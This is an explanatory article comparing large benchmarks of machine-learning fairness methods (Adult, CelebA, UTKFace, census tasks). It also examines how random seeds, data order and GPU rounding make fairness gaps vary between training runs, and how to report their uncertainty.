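The reply is also no reason to prefer "Attractive" over other targets. In their UTKFace experiment, Majee and Iyer created an association between race and gender themselves. They chose training photographs so that men outnumbered women by two, three or four to one in one racial group, with the opposite ratio in the other, and then tested on balanced data. At four to one, with groups of equal size, race predicts gender with an AUC of 0.80, about as well as "Husband" predicts sex in Adult. The researchers know exactly how strong the association is, and a perfect classifier would have no gap. CelebA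 also has another target linked to sex, "Blond Hair", and readers can check its labels against the photographs.

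## Comparing many fairness methods on the same data

A researcher who introduces a fairness method usually chooses the data, the settings and the rival methods, and has little incentive to tune the rivals as carefully. Researchers have tried to remove this advantage in four large comparisons that run many methods under the same conditions. Han and colleagues tested methods on Adult, CelebA and UTKFace, among other datasets. Cruz and Hardt used census and health surveys, and Simson and colleagues assembled FairGround, a collection of tabular datasets. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) contains the newest results for photographs.

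| | Data | Scale | Fairness methods | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 14 tasks with tables or photographs | 45,079 runs | 7, all in-processing | Neural networks with fixed training settings |
| Cruz and Hardt | 5 census tasks and a health survey | 11,000 models | 5 pre- or in-processing, plus post-processing | Four types, each with many settings |
| Simson and colleagues | 44 tabular datasets | 5,440 models | 7, of all three types | Mostly logistic regression |
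| Tan and colleagues | 7 image datasets | Over 10,000 GPU hours | 13, of all three types | Image networks, tuned for each dataset |

### Accuracy on Adult in older papers

Han and colleagues list the accuracies on Adult from five papers published between 2013 and 2018: about 68%, 70%, 82%, 83% and 85%. A program that always answers "no" gets 75%, and every fairness gap is zero. If the two papers with the lowest accuracies measured accuracy in the usual way, their methods had lower accuracy and larger gaps than that program.

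To prevent such differences, Han and colleagues prepared the data in the same way for every method. They rescaled the numerical features, turned each category into its own yes-or-no column, and used a version of Adult with 45,222 people, the number left after dropping everyone with a missing value. The software behind FairGround instead keeps incomplete records by default, filling a missing number with the median and a missing category with a placeholder. Data preparation can therefore still cause the two comparisons' results on Adult to differ.

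### The gap before any fairness method

Han and colleagues first trained a baseline model ten times on each task, with different seeds and data splits, and averaged the results. These are the averages for gaps between men and women, alongside the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

| Dataset and target | Always the same answer | Baseline accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
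|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | 75% | 85.4% | 16.7 points | 7.9 points |
| CelebA, "Attractive" | 51% | 78.2% | 52.4 points | 35.5 points |
| CelebA, "Smiling" | 52% | 90.0% | 14.1 points | 6.5 points |
| CelebA, "Wavy Hair" | 68% | 82.5% | 33.9 points | 39.6 points |
| UTKFace, age | 53% | 83.3% | 25.7 points | 17.2 points |

The figure for "Attractive" is within half a point of the 52.8 that Shkabrii and colleagues measured, and both are well above the 40-point difference in the labels. On Adult, the baseline's gap is smaller than the 19.8-point difference in base rates. Han and colleagues also report a p-rule of about 33% for Adult, which together with the gap implies that the baseline predicted high incomes for roughly 25% of men and 8% of women. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than $50,000, so the baseline predicted too few high earners in both groups, which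 narrowed the gap. A fairness method on CelebA can therefore start by removing the baseline's exaggeration of the difference in the labels, which is absent on Adult.

The image baselines were probably undertrained. According to the paper's appendix, each network trained for 150 steps with 128 photographs at a time. If a step means one such batch, the network processed 19,200 photographs, less than a tenth of CelebA. The photographs were also only 48 pixels wide. The accuracies for "Attractive" and "Smiling" are two or three points below those of the system Liu and colleagues built in 2014. The paper also gives two values for the learning rate, which controls how much training changes the network at each step: 0.001 in the text and 0.01 in the appendix.

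### Datasets without a stable gap

A benchmark can't show that a method reduces a gap if the baseline has hardly any gap to reduce. Han and colleagues rated each combination of dataset and sensitive attribute as suitable, unsuitable because the gap was too small, or doubtful because the gap varied too much between runs. They rated all the combinations from Adult, CelebA and UTKFace as suitable.

The unsuitable combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute were race in the larger census income dataset (KDD), and both sex and race in three newer census tasks, which predict employment, public health insurance and whether someone has moved house. The doubtful combinations were age in Bank Marketing and both sex and age in German Credit.

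These verdicts depend on the metric and the model. On the employment task, the demographic parity gap between men and women was only 0.6 points, but the equalized odds gap was about 11 points and varied little between runs. On the moving task, the baseline's accuracy was 76.8%, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 76.5%. The network gave nearly everyone the same answer, so we can learn little about the data from its demographic parity gap of 0.2 points.

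Requiring a stable gap is also a low standard for a dataset. Han and colleagues approved COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, because its gaps were large enough. Cruz and Hardt refused to use it because other researchers had found serious problems in how the data were collected, including features that reveal the outcome a model is supposed to predict.

### The best penalty and the unstable adversary

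Han and colleagues concluded that a method called HSIC offered the best balance of accuracy and fairness overall. The method is named after the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. During training, it adds a penalty based on how strongly the model's predictions depend on the sensitive attribute, according to this measure. It did better on tables than on photographs.

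This ranking is based on plots that pool results from many datasets. Han and colleagues divided each accuracy and each gap by the baseline's to put the results on one scale. The pooled plots for tabular data include the three census tasks they had judged unsuitable, which distorts the scale. When the baseline's gap is 0.2 points, a method with a gap of 0.4 points appears to double the unfairness, though the difference is negligible.

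Adversarial debiasing was the least predictable of the methods. It trains one network to predict the target label and a second to predict the person's group from the first network's predictions. The first network learns to be accurate while making the second one fail. Raising the strength setting reduced the gap for most other methods, but the adversarial results showed no clear pattern.

Another adversarial method, LAFTR, had the most stable gaps of any fairness method during training. It also trains a second network to guess the group, but from the first network's internal description of the person instead of its final prediction. The pooled plots for photographs leave out both adversarial methods, so the evidence on adversarial training comes mainly from tabular data.

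### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt asked whether complicated methods do better than setting a separate threshold for each group. They thought two errors had made this simple form of post-processing look worse than it is.

The first error is holding models to different fairness standards. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 85% and an equalized odds gap of 20 points, while a fairness-trained model has 82% and 5 points. A researcher post-processes the ordinary model by adjusting its thresholds until its gap is zero, which lowers its accuracy to 80%. The fairness-trained model then seems better, but it still has a 5-point gap. If the ordinary model's thresholds were adjusted to leave the same gap, it might reach 83% accuracy and outperform the fairness-trained model. Researchers usually required a gap of exactly zero from post-processing because there was a simple algorithm for that case.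 Cruz and Hardt provided an algorithm that works for any permitted gap.

The second error is starting from unequal models, for example when the fairness method uses gradient boosting and post-processing uses logistic regression, which is usually less accurate on tables. The solution is to recover an unconstrained version of the fairness-trained model, a step that Cruz and Hardt call unprocessing. Their full procedure for each dataset was:

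1. Train 1,000 models, some with fairness methods and some without.
2. Take each model's scores and choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy on validation data, ignoring the gap. This is the unprocessing step.
3. Pick the model that is now the most accurate.
4. For this one model, find the most accurate thresholds that keep the gap at zero, then within 1 point, 2 points and so on.
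5. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

Unprocessing works because thresholds can undo some effects of fairness training. If the training only raised every score in group B by 0.2, raising group B's threshold by 0.2 restores the original answers. If the training also made the scores separate high earners from low earners less accurately within a group, no threshold can reverse that, and the unprocessed model will be less accurate than an ordinary one.

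The thresholds on the single most accurate model matched or beat every other model in all 11 tests, within the margin of error. The tests were five census tasks, each run with four racial groups and again with two, and a health survey. The comparison covered five pre- and in-processing methods, combined with up to four types of model. Hardt had a stake in the outcome because he had helped to introduce this form of post-processing in 2016, but Cruz had helped to develop FairGBM, one of the methods that did not beat it.

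An ordinary model didn't always score best. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. This is weak evidence that fairness training improves a model. The winning models used gradient boosting, and five of the six combinations of method and model type that used it included a fairness method. Each combination was trained 50 times with random settings, so one of those five would have won most of the time even if fairness training had made no difference. Some of the fairness methods also used far more computing time, and one took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

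The number of groups greatly affected the gaps. On the census income task, the most accurate model had an equalized odds gap of 38 points across four racial groups but 16 points when the data included only white and Black people.

### When group thresholds will not work

Separate thresholds are only possible if the decision-maker knows each person's group. A lender that doesn't record race cannot set thresholds by race. Most in-processing methods need the sensitive attribute only during training, so they remain useful where post-processing is impossible.

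To equalize both error rates exactly, post-processing may also have to randomize some decisions, so that two applicants with the same score in the same group can get different outcomes. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a 5-point gap in error rates between groups made randomization unnecessary.

Cruz and Hardt's conclusion also depends on the model having good scores. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, setting thresholds on them is close to the best way to equalize error rates. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on large tables. Cruz and Hardt tested no photographs, and an image network's scores may be further from the best possible. They also looked only at equalized odds, so their experiments don't show that thresholds are the best way to achieve demographic parity.

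### Rankings that change with the dataset

With only a few datasets, a researcher can't tell whether a method works well in general or only on those datasets. Simson and colleagues therefore ran seven methods and a baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, using five seeds for each (136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models). The datasets ranged from 118 records to more than three million.

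No method was consistently the best. Three tended to rank well: learning fair representations (LFR), adversarial debiasing and grid search reduction, which trains many models with different weights on the records and picks one. But their rankings changed considerably from one combination to the next, and LFR sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

Simson and colleagues compared each model with a logistic regression on two measures of predictive quality and two gaps, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the methods' effects were tiny, often 0.01 or less. When several methods barely change anything, small chance differences determine their order, so some of the instability in the rankings may come from near-ties rather than real differences between datasets.

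The researchers also trained models to predict each method's performance from the characteristics of the dataset. For the equalized odds gap, one influential characteristic for every method was how accurately the other columns predict the sensitive attribute. This is likely because a baseline model has little opportunity to treat groups differently if the other columns don't reveal who belongs to which group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021), an older comparison of about 3,000 models, found that bias grew as the attributes in its data became more correlated.

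Differences in base rates mattered for some methods but hardly at all for others. The success of adversarial debiasing depended more on structural features, such as the share of yes-or-no columns, than on how predictable the group was. These characteristics help predict whether a method will succeed, but the results don't prove that changing one would change the outcome. The 136 combinations also overlap, because several can come from one dataset and include the same people. Simson and colleagues call their experiments illustrative and warn against reading them as definitive rankings.

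### A tuned baseline on photographs

Tan and colleagues suspected that many fairness methods had beaten only poorly trained baselines. They criticised the benchmark by Han and colleagues for covering mostly older methods and for tuning too little. In their own experiments, they tuned every method, including the baseline, separately on each dataset. They used CelebA to predict "Wavy Hair" and compare results for men and women, and UTKFace to predict gender and compare results for white and non-white people.

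As the baseline, they chose the candidate whose accuracies for the two groups were closest to the best that any candidate reached for each group. If those best accuracies were 90% for women and 85% for men, a candidate with 89% and 84% would be chosen over one with 90% and 80%. For each fairness method, they then looked for a version that was more accurate than this baseline for both groups. If none existed, they accepted one that was more accurate for the worse-off group but less accurate for the other, and failing that, the version closest to the baseline.

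Many fairness methods did not reliably beat the tuned baseline. On CelebA, only two of the 13 methods had higher average accuracy than the baseline, by at most 0.15 points. The table shows four of the results. Tan and colleagues report demographic parity as a score where higher is better. This score appears to be 100 minus the gap, so the table converts it to a gap on that assumption.

| CelebA, "Wavy Hair" | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worse-off group | Accuracy gap | Demographic parity gap |
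|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 86.6% | 83.8% | 6.8 points | 32.8 points |
| RandAugment | 86.7% | 83.9% | 6.8 points | 32.6 points |
| GapReg | 85.6% | 83.2% | 5.9 points | 24.1 points |
| MCDP | 80.3% | 77.1% | 7.5 points | 6.9 points |

GapReg and MCDP both penalize differences between groups during training, and both reduced the demographic parity gap. MCDP removed most of the gap but lowered accuracy by six points. Whether it beat the baseline depends on how much someone values demographic parity. The selection rule is based only on accuracy in each group, so it gives demographic parity no weight.

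Tuning improved accuracy much more than fairness. The baseline is four points more accurate than the one Han and colleagues trained for the same target, but its demographic parity gap is only about one point smaller. The optimizer (the procedure that updates the network during training) and whether the network had already been trained on other pictures mattered most. Batch size and network depth had weaker or less consistent effects. Han and colleagues likewise found no clear relationship between size and fairness among nine image networks, though the largest had 11 times as many parameters as the smallest.

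Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment, a general training technique rather than a fairness method. It randomly alters the training pictures, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, so that the network learns from more varied examples. It raised average accuracy on all seven datasets. The accuracy gap between groups widened slightly on five of them, including CelebA and UTKFace, although Tan and colleagues describe RandAugment as improving fairness too. The demographic parity score improved on five, usually by less than a point. RandAugment's main advantage was that it generally helped both groups, or at least harmed neither.

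Choosing settings on validation data was unreliable for many of the other methods. DFR, for example, appeared to help both groups on all seven datasets in validation, but on only two in testing. Across all the methods, the verdict was the same on validation and test data in just over half of the cases.

A statistical test found no significant difference between many of the methods, but this is weak evidence that they are equally good. With 13 methods, including the baseline, and only seven datasets, the standard formula for this test requires two methods' average ranks to differ by about seven places out of a possible 12, so only a very consistent advantage would be significant.

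The baseline on UTKFace left little room for improvement. It predicted gender with 92.8% accuracy, and its accuracy differed by 2.3 points between racial groups. Its demographic parity gap was about 5.5 points, whereas Han and colleagues found a gap of 23.3 points between racial groups when they predicted age on the same dataset. The choice of target can therefore make UTKFace an easy or a hard test.

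Gains came more easily on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs grouped by land or water background, where several methods improved both accuracy and fairness. Tan and colleagues advise against relying on such datasets because they may make fairness problems between groups of people look easier to solve than they are.

### Large vision-language models

Tan and colleagues also tested models that answer written questions about pictures. They gave these models no training on the task and asked, for example, whether the person in the photograph had wavy hair. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

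| | CelebA accuracy | CelebA demographic parity gap | UTKFace accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 86.6% | 32.8 points | 92.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 44.8% | 8.1 points | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.8% | 8.3 points | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.0% | 25.5 points | 97.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7% | 28.5 points | 97.0% |

All four were better than the baseline at recognizing gender in UTKFace but worse than it on CelebA. Always answering "not wavy" for hair in CelebA would be right 68% of the time, with no gap between groups. LLaVA did much worse than that constant answer, and Qwen did barely better.

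Some of the vision-language models' errors on CelebA may be disagreements about what counts as wavy hair, since Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed about it only 70% of the time. The baseline had an advantage because it was trained on the labelling company's judgements and the vision-language models were not.

Larger models were usually more accurate, but not consistently fairer. Averaged over the datasets, the accuracy gap for LLaVA rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points as the model grew from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters. For Gemma 3, it fell from 10.5 points in the smallest version to 3.2 in the largest. Switching to a different model family made more difference than choosing a larger model.

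### Why the comparisons disagree

The findings conflict most on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt found that group thresholds were never worse than the alternatives, while Simson and colleagues included the same kind of method and found no consistent winner. Differences in the underlying model probably explain much of this. Cruz and Hardt applied thresholds to the most accurate of 1,000 models, but Simson and colleagues applied them to a logistic regression, whose scores may be far from the best possible. Dataset size also matters, because in a dataset with a few hundred records, the threshold for a small group depends on a handful of people. Cruz and Hardt's smallest dataset had 49,000 records.

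The two comparisons also disagree about LFR, which ranked well in FairGround but poorly on the census tasks, probably because they score methods differently. Cruz and Hardt report that LFR can achieve a very small gap, but only with a large loss of accuracy. Such a method ranks well when methods are scored on the gap alone, but poorly when its accuracy is compared with that of other methods with the same gap.

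The findings on adversarial debiasing conflict less than the rankings suggest. The method often ranked well in FairGround, but Simson and colleagues also saw sharp trade-offs between its fairness and its accuracy. Han and colleagues complained that it was hard to control, which is compatible with a good average rank.

Whether fairness has to reduce accuracy depends partly on the baseline. Han and colleagues found a trade-off between the two, whereas Tan and colleagues argue that data augmentation can improve both. If a model is undertrained, better training can help every group at once. Once it is well trained, further reductions in the demographic parity gap sacrifice more accuracy, as MCDP's results on CelebA illustrate. By Cruz and Hardt's reasoning, RandAugment simply produces a better underlying model, so a fair test would use it for the baseline and every fairness method.

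## Training the same model many times

Training a neural network twice on the same dataset with the same settings usually produces two slightly different models. Their accuracies tend to be close, but their gaps between groups can differ by several percentage points. A fairness method can therefore beat a baseline in a published comparison only because of random variation between training runs.

### What can differ between two runs

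- **Split:** different people end up in the training data and the test data.
- **Starting weights:** a neural network begins with random numbers, which training then adjusts.
- **Order of the data:** a network goes through the training data in small batches and adjusts its weights after each one. Most programs reshuffle the data for every epoch, which is one full pass through it.
- **Other deliberate randomness:** some programs alter the training pictures at random, or use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step.
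- **Rounding:** the same sum can come out slightly differently when many processors share the work.

A researcher can fix the first four with a seed, but not the rounding. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that graphics processors (GPUs) add long sums in parallel, in an order that varies from run to run. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order affects the total. Suppose a computer that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, and gets 100 again after the second addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

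*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) held everything except the processor constant across training runs. Runs on a CPU gave identical predictions, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 training steps.

Such tiny differences grow because training a deep network is unstable. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image network, then trained it again after changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three epochs, one version was 41% accurate and the other 31%. Both finished at about 90%, but networks with equal accuracy can still make different predictions. In a larger experiment, pairs of networks that differed only in rounding disagreed on 10.5% of the test pictures.

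Summers and Dinneen did not find this instability in models with a single layer, such as logistic regression. Such a model has one best solution, and a well-chosen training procedure reaches it from any starting point. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a fairness correction for logistic regression with 20 seeds, and the results for gender and residency were identical every time. For age, only the smallest category's rates changed, by at most half a percentage point. Repeating a run with new seeds is therefore much less informative for logistic regression than for a neural network, though a new data split can change the results of either.

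### Different splits

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran each fairness method on ten random splits of Adult and four other datasets. The fairness scores varied a surprising amount from split to split. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, one method seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its fairness score varied so much that the researchers thought it might be a poor choice. They recommended reporting results from several random splits.

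A new split changes both the people the model learns from and the people used to measure the gap, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. The effect of changing the test group is large in small datasets. The smallest dataset, on promotion exams for firefighters, has 118 people, so a test set of one third has about 39. If 15 of them belonged to one group, a single changed prediction would move that group's rate by almost seven percentage points.

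*FairPrep* (2019) could not reproduce these results directly but found a similar level of variation in models with default settings. It also found that Friedler and colleagues had tuned the fairness methods but not the baselines, so some of the variation may come from poorly fitted models.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) used 100 splits, with 1,001 runs on each. The average error rate was similar across splits, but individual models could be unfair to either white or non-white people. One wrongly gave a positive prediction to 21.4% of white people and 17.9% of non-white people, while others made more errors on non-white people.

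More runs can't correct for a test set with an unusual mix of people. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) used Adult to test eight fairness methods based on large language models, with three seeds for each kind of test set. Switching from balanced test sets to random ones increased the demographic parity gap by 138% on average and the equal opportunity gap by 50%. A researcher who used only balanced test sets could have missed these larger gaps, however many seeds they ran.

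### Sixteen runs with the same seed

In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) measured how much fairness results change when only low-level software effects, such as rounding, differ between training runs. They reproduced 27 techniques (22 fairness methods and five baselines) on four image datasets, including CelebA. They trained a model with each technique 16 times, using the same data split, starting weights and data order, and scored the resulting 432 models on seven fairness metrics.

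| Dataset and technique | Demographic parity gap: range | Standard deviation | Equal opportunity gap: range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, L2 penalty | 12.6 points | 2.9 | 7.2 points | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10S, gradient reversal | 1.7 points | 0.5 | 7.2 points | 2.0 |
| MS-COCO, baseline | Under 0.1 points | Under 0.1 | 1.9 points | 0.6 |

For the CelebA technique in the first row, the demographic parity gap ranged from 27.3% to 39.9% across runs. The paper's abstract calls this "12.6% fairness variance", but 12.6 percentage points is the range. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is about 8.4 (the square of the standard deviation, 2.9).

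A range is also a poor measure for comparing experiments, because it tends to grow with the number of runs. If the gaps followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, the range would typically be about 10 points for 16 runs and about 15 for 100. The 12.6-point range was the widest among 189 combinations of technique and metric, so it is not typical.

Smaller differences between runs can still change whether a method passes a fairness test. Qian and colleagues assessed another CelebA method using a ratio measure on which 0% is perfectly fair. They applied a limit of 20%, which had been used in a US legal case. One run passed at 17.9% and another failed at 20.4%.

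Ratios are especially unstable when positive predictions are rare. For the MS-COCO baseline, which recognizes objects in photographs, the ratio measure for one type of object ranged from 0% to 100% between runs, while the demographic parity gap varied by at most 1.6 points for any object.

Qian and colleagues also compared each fairness method with its baseline on every metric, for a total of 154 comparisons. In 120 of them, the two ranges of scores did not overlap, so any single pair of runs would have ranked the two correctly. In 14 of the other 34, the fairness method was worse on average, but at least one of its runs looked fairer than a run of the baseline. On CIFAR-10S, for example, gradient reversal averaged 8.7% for bias amplification (how far a model exaggerates an imbalance in its training data), against 7.4% for the baseline. A researcher with one run of each could have seen 6.1%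 for gradient reversal and 7.8% for the baseline, and concluded that the method worked.

Those 14 comparisons are 9% of the total, but a researcher's chance of being misled in this way is lower. Sixteen runs of each technique make 256 possible pairs, and a comparison counts among the 14 even if only one pair is misleading. But every run used the same seed, and using different seeds, as separate research teams normally would, could widen the ranges.

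Some fairness methods make results less stable. In 36 of the 103 comparisons where a method reduced bias, the bias also varied significantly more between runs. Tan and colleagues report a similar pattern on CelebA. GapReg had the best average equalized odds score of their 13 methods, but also the largest standard deviation, at 5.8 points, compared with 0.6 for the tuned baseline. No method's accuracy had a standard deviation above 0.8 points, so accuracy revealed little of this instability.

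Researchers can set the software to add numbers in a fixed order. Qian and colleagues found in 2021 that this deterministic mode could not remove all the variation they had measured. Zhuang and colleagues found that ten common image networks took 1% to 111% more computing time in this mode on one type of GPU. Even a perfectly repeatable program gives only one of the fairness gaps that a method could have produced.

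### Starting weights and data order

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the effects of starting weights and data order, which a seed normally changes together. They compared men with women on two newer census tasks, predicting income and employment in California, and on the "Smiling" label in CelebA. For each task they trained a small network 50 times changing only the starting weights, 50 times changing only the data order, and 50 times changing both, always with the same split.

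Each run lasted 300 epochs. Accuracy had settled by epoch 100, but the average odds gap kept changing from one epoch to the next. The researchers calculated the correlation between the gaps in different runs, where 1 means the gaps rose and fell perfectly in step and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Same data order, different starting weights | Same starting weights, different data order |
|---|---|---|
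| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| CelebA, "Smiling" | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Networks with different starting weights had almost the same gap at each epoch if they saw the data in the same order. Networks with the same starting weights but different data orders had unrelated gaps.

The most recent batches affect the model's predictions most. Each batch had 128 people, and by chance some batches had more high-earning women than others. Several batches in a row with more high-earning women would raise the model's scores for women with similar records, moving some of them from just below the threshold to just above it. Later batches may reverse this. The final gap therefore depends partly on which people happened to come last. Training longer doesn't solve this, since the gap was still changing in a run of 3,000 epochs.

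To test this explanation, Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models from different stages of 50 runs and trained them further on the same sequence of batches. The models' gaps became more alike as the shared sequence got longer, and one epoch removed much of the variation.

They could also control the gap by changing only the order of the training data. In one experiment, the last batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. After one epoch, the model's gap was competitive with those of established fairness methods. With three low earners for every high earner, the gap was wider than the baseline's. Someone could therefore make a model look more or less fair by reordering the data, with little effect on its overall performance.

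### Why small groups change most

In the income task, high-earning women were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and label. Their predictions were almost twice as likely to change at least once between epochs as those of any other group. Ganesh and colleagues also found that the model was less certain about these women, so more of them were close to the threshold.

Group size matters even when everyone's prediction is equally likely to change, because each change has a larger effect on a small group's error rate. Zhuang and colleagues trained an image network on CelebA ten times to predict an attribute, apparently "Blond Hair", with 22,880 positive women and 1,387 positive men in the training data. The standard deviation across runs of the false negative rate, the share of positives a model misses, was up to 4.6 times as large for men as for men and women combined.

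Most of that difference could arise because so few of the positives are men. If predictions change independently, the standard deviation of a rate shrinks with the square root of the number of people. There are 17.5 times as many positives overall as among men, so the standard deviation for men would be about 4.2 times the overall one. This instability directly affects the equal opportunity gap.

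### Using the epochs of one run

Training a network 50 times takes a lot of computation. The gap changes from epoch to epoch for much the same reason that it changes from run to run, so Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring it at many epochs of a single run instead. They estimate that 50 epochs of one run can replace 50 runs, with a fiftieth of the computation.

A statistical test found no significant difference between the final gaps from 200 runs and the gaps from about 200 epochs of one run. The two cumulative distributions differed by at most 7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the distributions are similar, but not that they are identical, because with samples of this size the test would usually flag only a difference of about 14 points or more.

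The shortcut can't measure variation between splits, because a single run uses only one. It also requires training to continue for many epochs after the model has stopped improving, and the image networks that Han and colleagues trained probably did not complete even one epoch. Ganesh and colleagues tested the shortcut only on small networks. For CelebA, they used a large pretrained network to convert each photograph into a list of numbers, and trained only a small network on top of it.

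### Deeper networks and fine-tuned language models

Qian and colleagues' results suggest that data order is less dominant in deep networks. Their 16 runs of each technique used the same data order, so if order alone determined the gap, the gaps should have been nearly identical. On CelebA, with an 18-layer network, the gaps differed by up to 12.6 points.

Summers and Dinneen also found no dominant source of variation in their 14-layer network. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when they varied only the starting weights, 0.25 for data order and 0.22 for rounding. They measured accuracy rather than fairness, but the instability they describe would explain both sets of results, because any small change can send a deep network's training down a different path, whereas a shallow network stays close to the path set by its data order. Ganesh and colleagues found that order still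 dominated when they added a second hidden layer, but that network was much shallower than one with 18 layers.

The best recent evidence on a fine-tuned large model comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech language model with six seeds and varied how much it compressed the audio. They measured the difference in word error rate between the best-served and worst-served groups as a fraction of the overall rate.

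In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8%. For the gender and age gaps, compression explained more than the seed, which accounted for only 9% and 5% of the variation, respectively. How much the seed matters therefore depends on which groups a researcher compares, even within one model.

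Every run began with the same weights, so the seed could affect only the data order and dropout. With dropout off, the standard deviation of the ethnicity gap was still 78% as large. This fits the finding that data order dominates, but Ginjala and colleagues do not claim to have proved it because they did not control rounding. The seed mattered less for most groups when the model was trained on 960 hours of more varied speech instead of 460 hours, but not when it was trained for three epochs instead of one.

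Differences between runs could still be an accident of a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2024) found that the accuracy of standard image networks varies between runs on their test pictures, but would vary little on the wider population those pictures came from. Ginjala and colleagues checked this for accents by increasing their test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The uncertainty from the choice of recordings shrank to a ninth, but the variation between seeds hardly changed, so for accents, at least, the models really did differ. Most of this variation accompanied differences in overall accuracy, so some seeds produced a model that was worse in general, not just less fair.

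Evidence on other language models is limited. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases with three seeds and notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning is expensive. The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) found that starting weights mattered more than randomness during training, the opposite of what Ganesh and colleagues found. The post covered only a few runs of a small model and measured how well the model predicted text, not fairness.

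### How many papers repeat their runs

Qian and colleagues searched 24,186 papers from seven conferences between 2016 and 2020 and found 32 on the fairness of deep learning classifiers. Only 11 of the 32 used several identical runs to evaluate their methods.

No newer count seems to exist for fairness research. The closest is from software defect prediction, a neighbouring field. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) examined 101 studies. The most common number of replications was one, in 26 studies, while six studies used 100. Just under half of the 101 studies used statistical tests. Some studies with one replication may still have tested on several parts of the data in turn, so they didn't necessarily rely on a single model.

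The number of runs varies widely between fairness papers. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) ran every method 20 times on random splits, which it describes as consistent with earlier work, while *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* used three seeds. In speech recognition, Ginjala and colleagues say that researchers almost always report fairness gaps from a single run.

The reporting checklist in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) includes questions about whether a paper gives error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for its main results, and what the error bars cover, such as different splits or starting weights. The coverage matters because an error bar from 20 splits and one from 20 seeds on a single split measure different things, even if they look the same on a chart.

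## What an average over repeated runs shows

Researchers who repeat their runs usually report an average, followed by a second number after a ± sign. For the ten runs of their baseline model on Adult, for example, Han and colleagues report an equalized odds gap of 14.16 ± 3.12 points between men and women. The 14.16 is the mean, or the sum of the ten gaps divided by ten. The 3.12 is the standard deviation, which describes how far a single run typically falls from the mean. (This gap probably adds the differences in true and false positive rates instead of taking the larger. The equal opportunity gap was only 7.9 points, and a 14-point difference in false positive rates would be implausibly large for this model.)

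The standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean itself. If the runs are independent, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs:

3.12 / √10 = 0.99 points.

Someone who plans to train one model needs the standard deviation. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about two thirds of new runs would have a gap between 11 and 17 points. The standard error is used to estimate the long-run average, and gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11.9 to 16.4 points. Forty runs instead of ten would halve the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same.

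### Runs that share the same people

Dividing by √10 assumes that the ten runs are independent, but they all used the same dataset. If each split puts 80% of the records in the training data, any two training sets share about 80% of their records, and any two test sets share about 20%.

The standard error of 0.99 is correct for estimating the average gap over all possible splits of these 45,222 people, because the ten random splits are independent draws. But it understates the uncertainty about the gap in a new sample from the same population, because all ten runs share whatever is unusual about this sample.

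If the results of any two runs have correlation ρ, the standard error must be multiplied by √(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of runs. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is √1.9, or about 1.4, so the standard error for Adult would be about 1.4 points. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of splits would leave a standard error of about one point.

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, apply this correction to K-fold cross-validation, where a researcher splits the data into K parts and trains K models, each tested on one part and trained on the rest. With ten parts, any two training sets share eight of their nine parts. Barrainkua and colleagues add up the correct and incorrect predictions from all the parts, then divide the totals by 1 + (K − 1)ρ. Researchers often assume that ρ is 1/K, in which case 1,000 predictions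 from ten parts count as about 526 independent ones.

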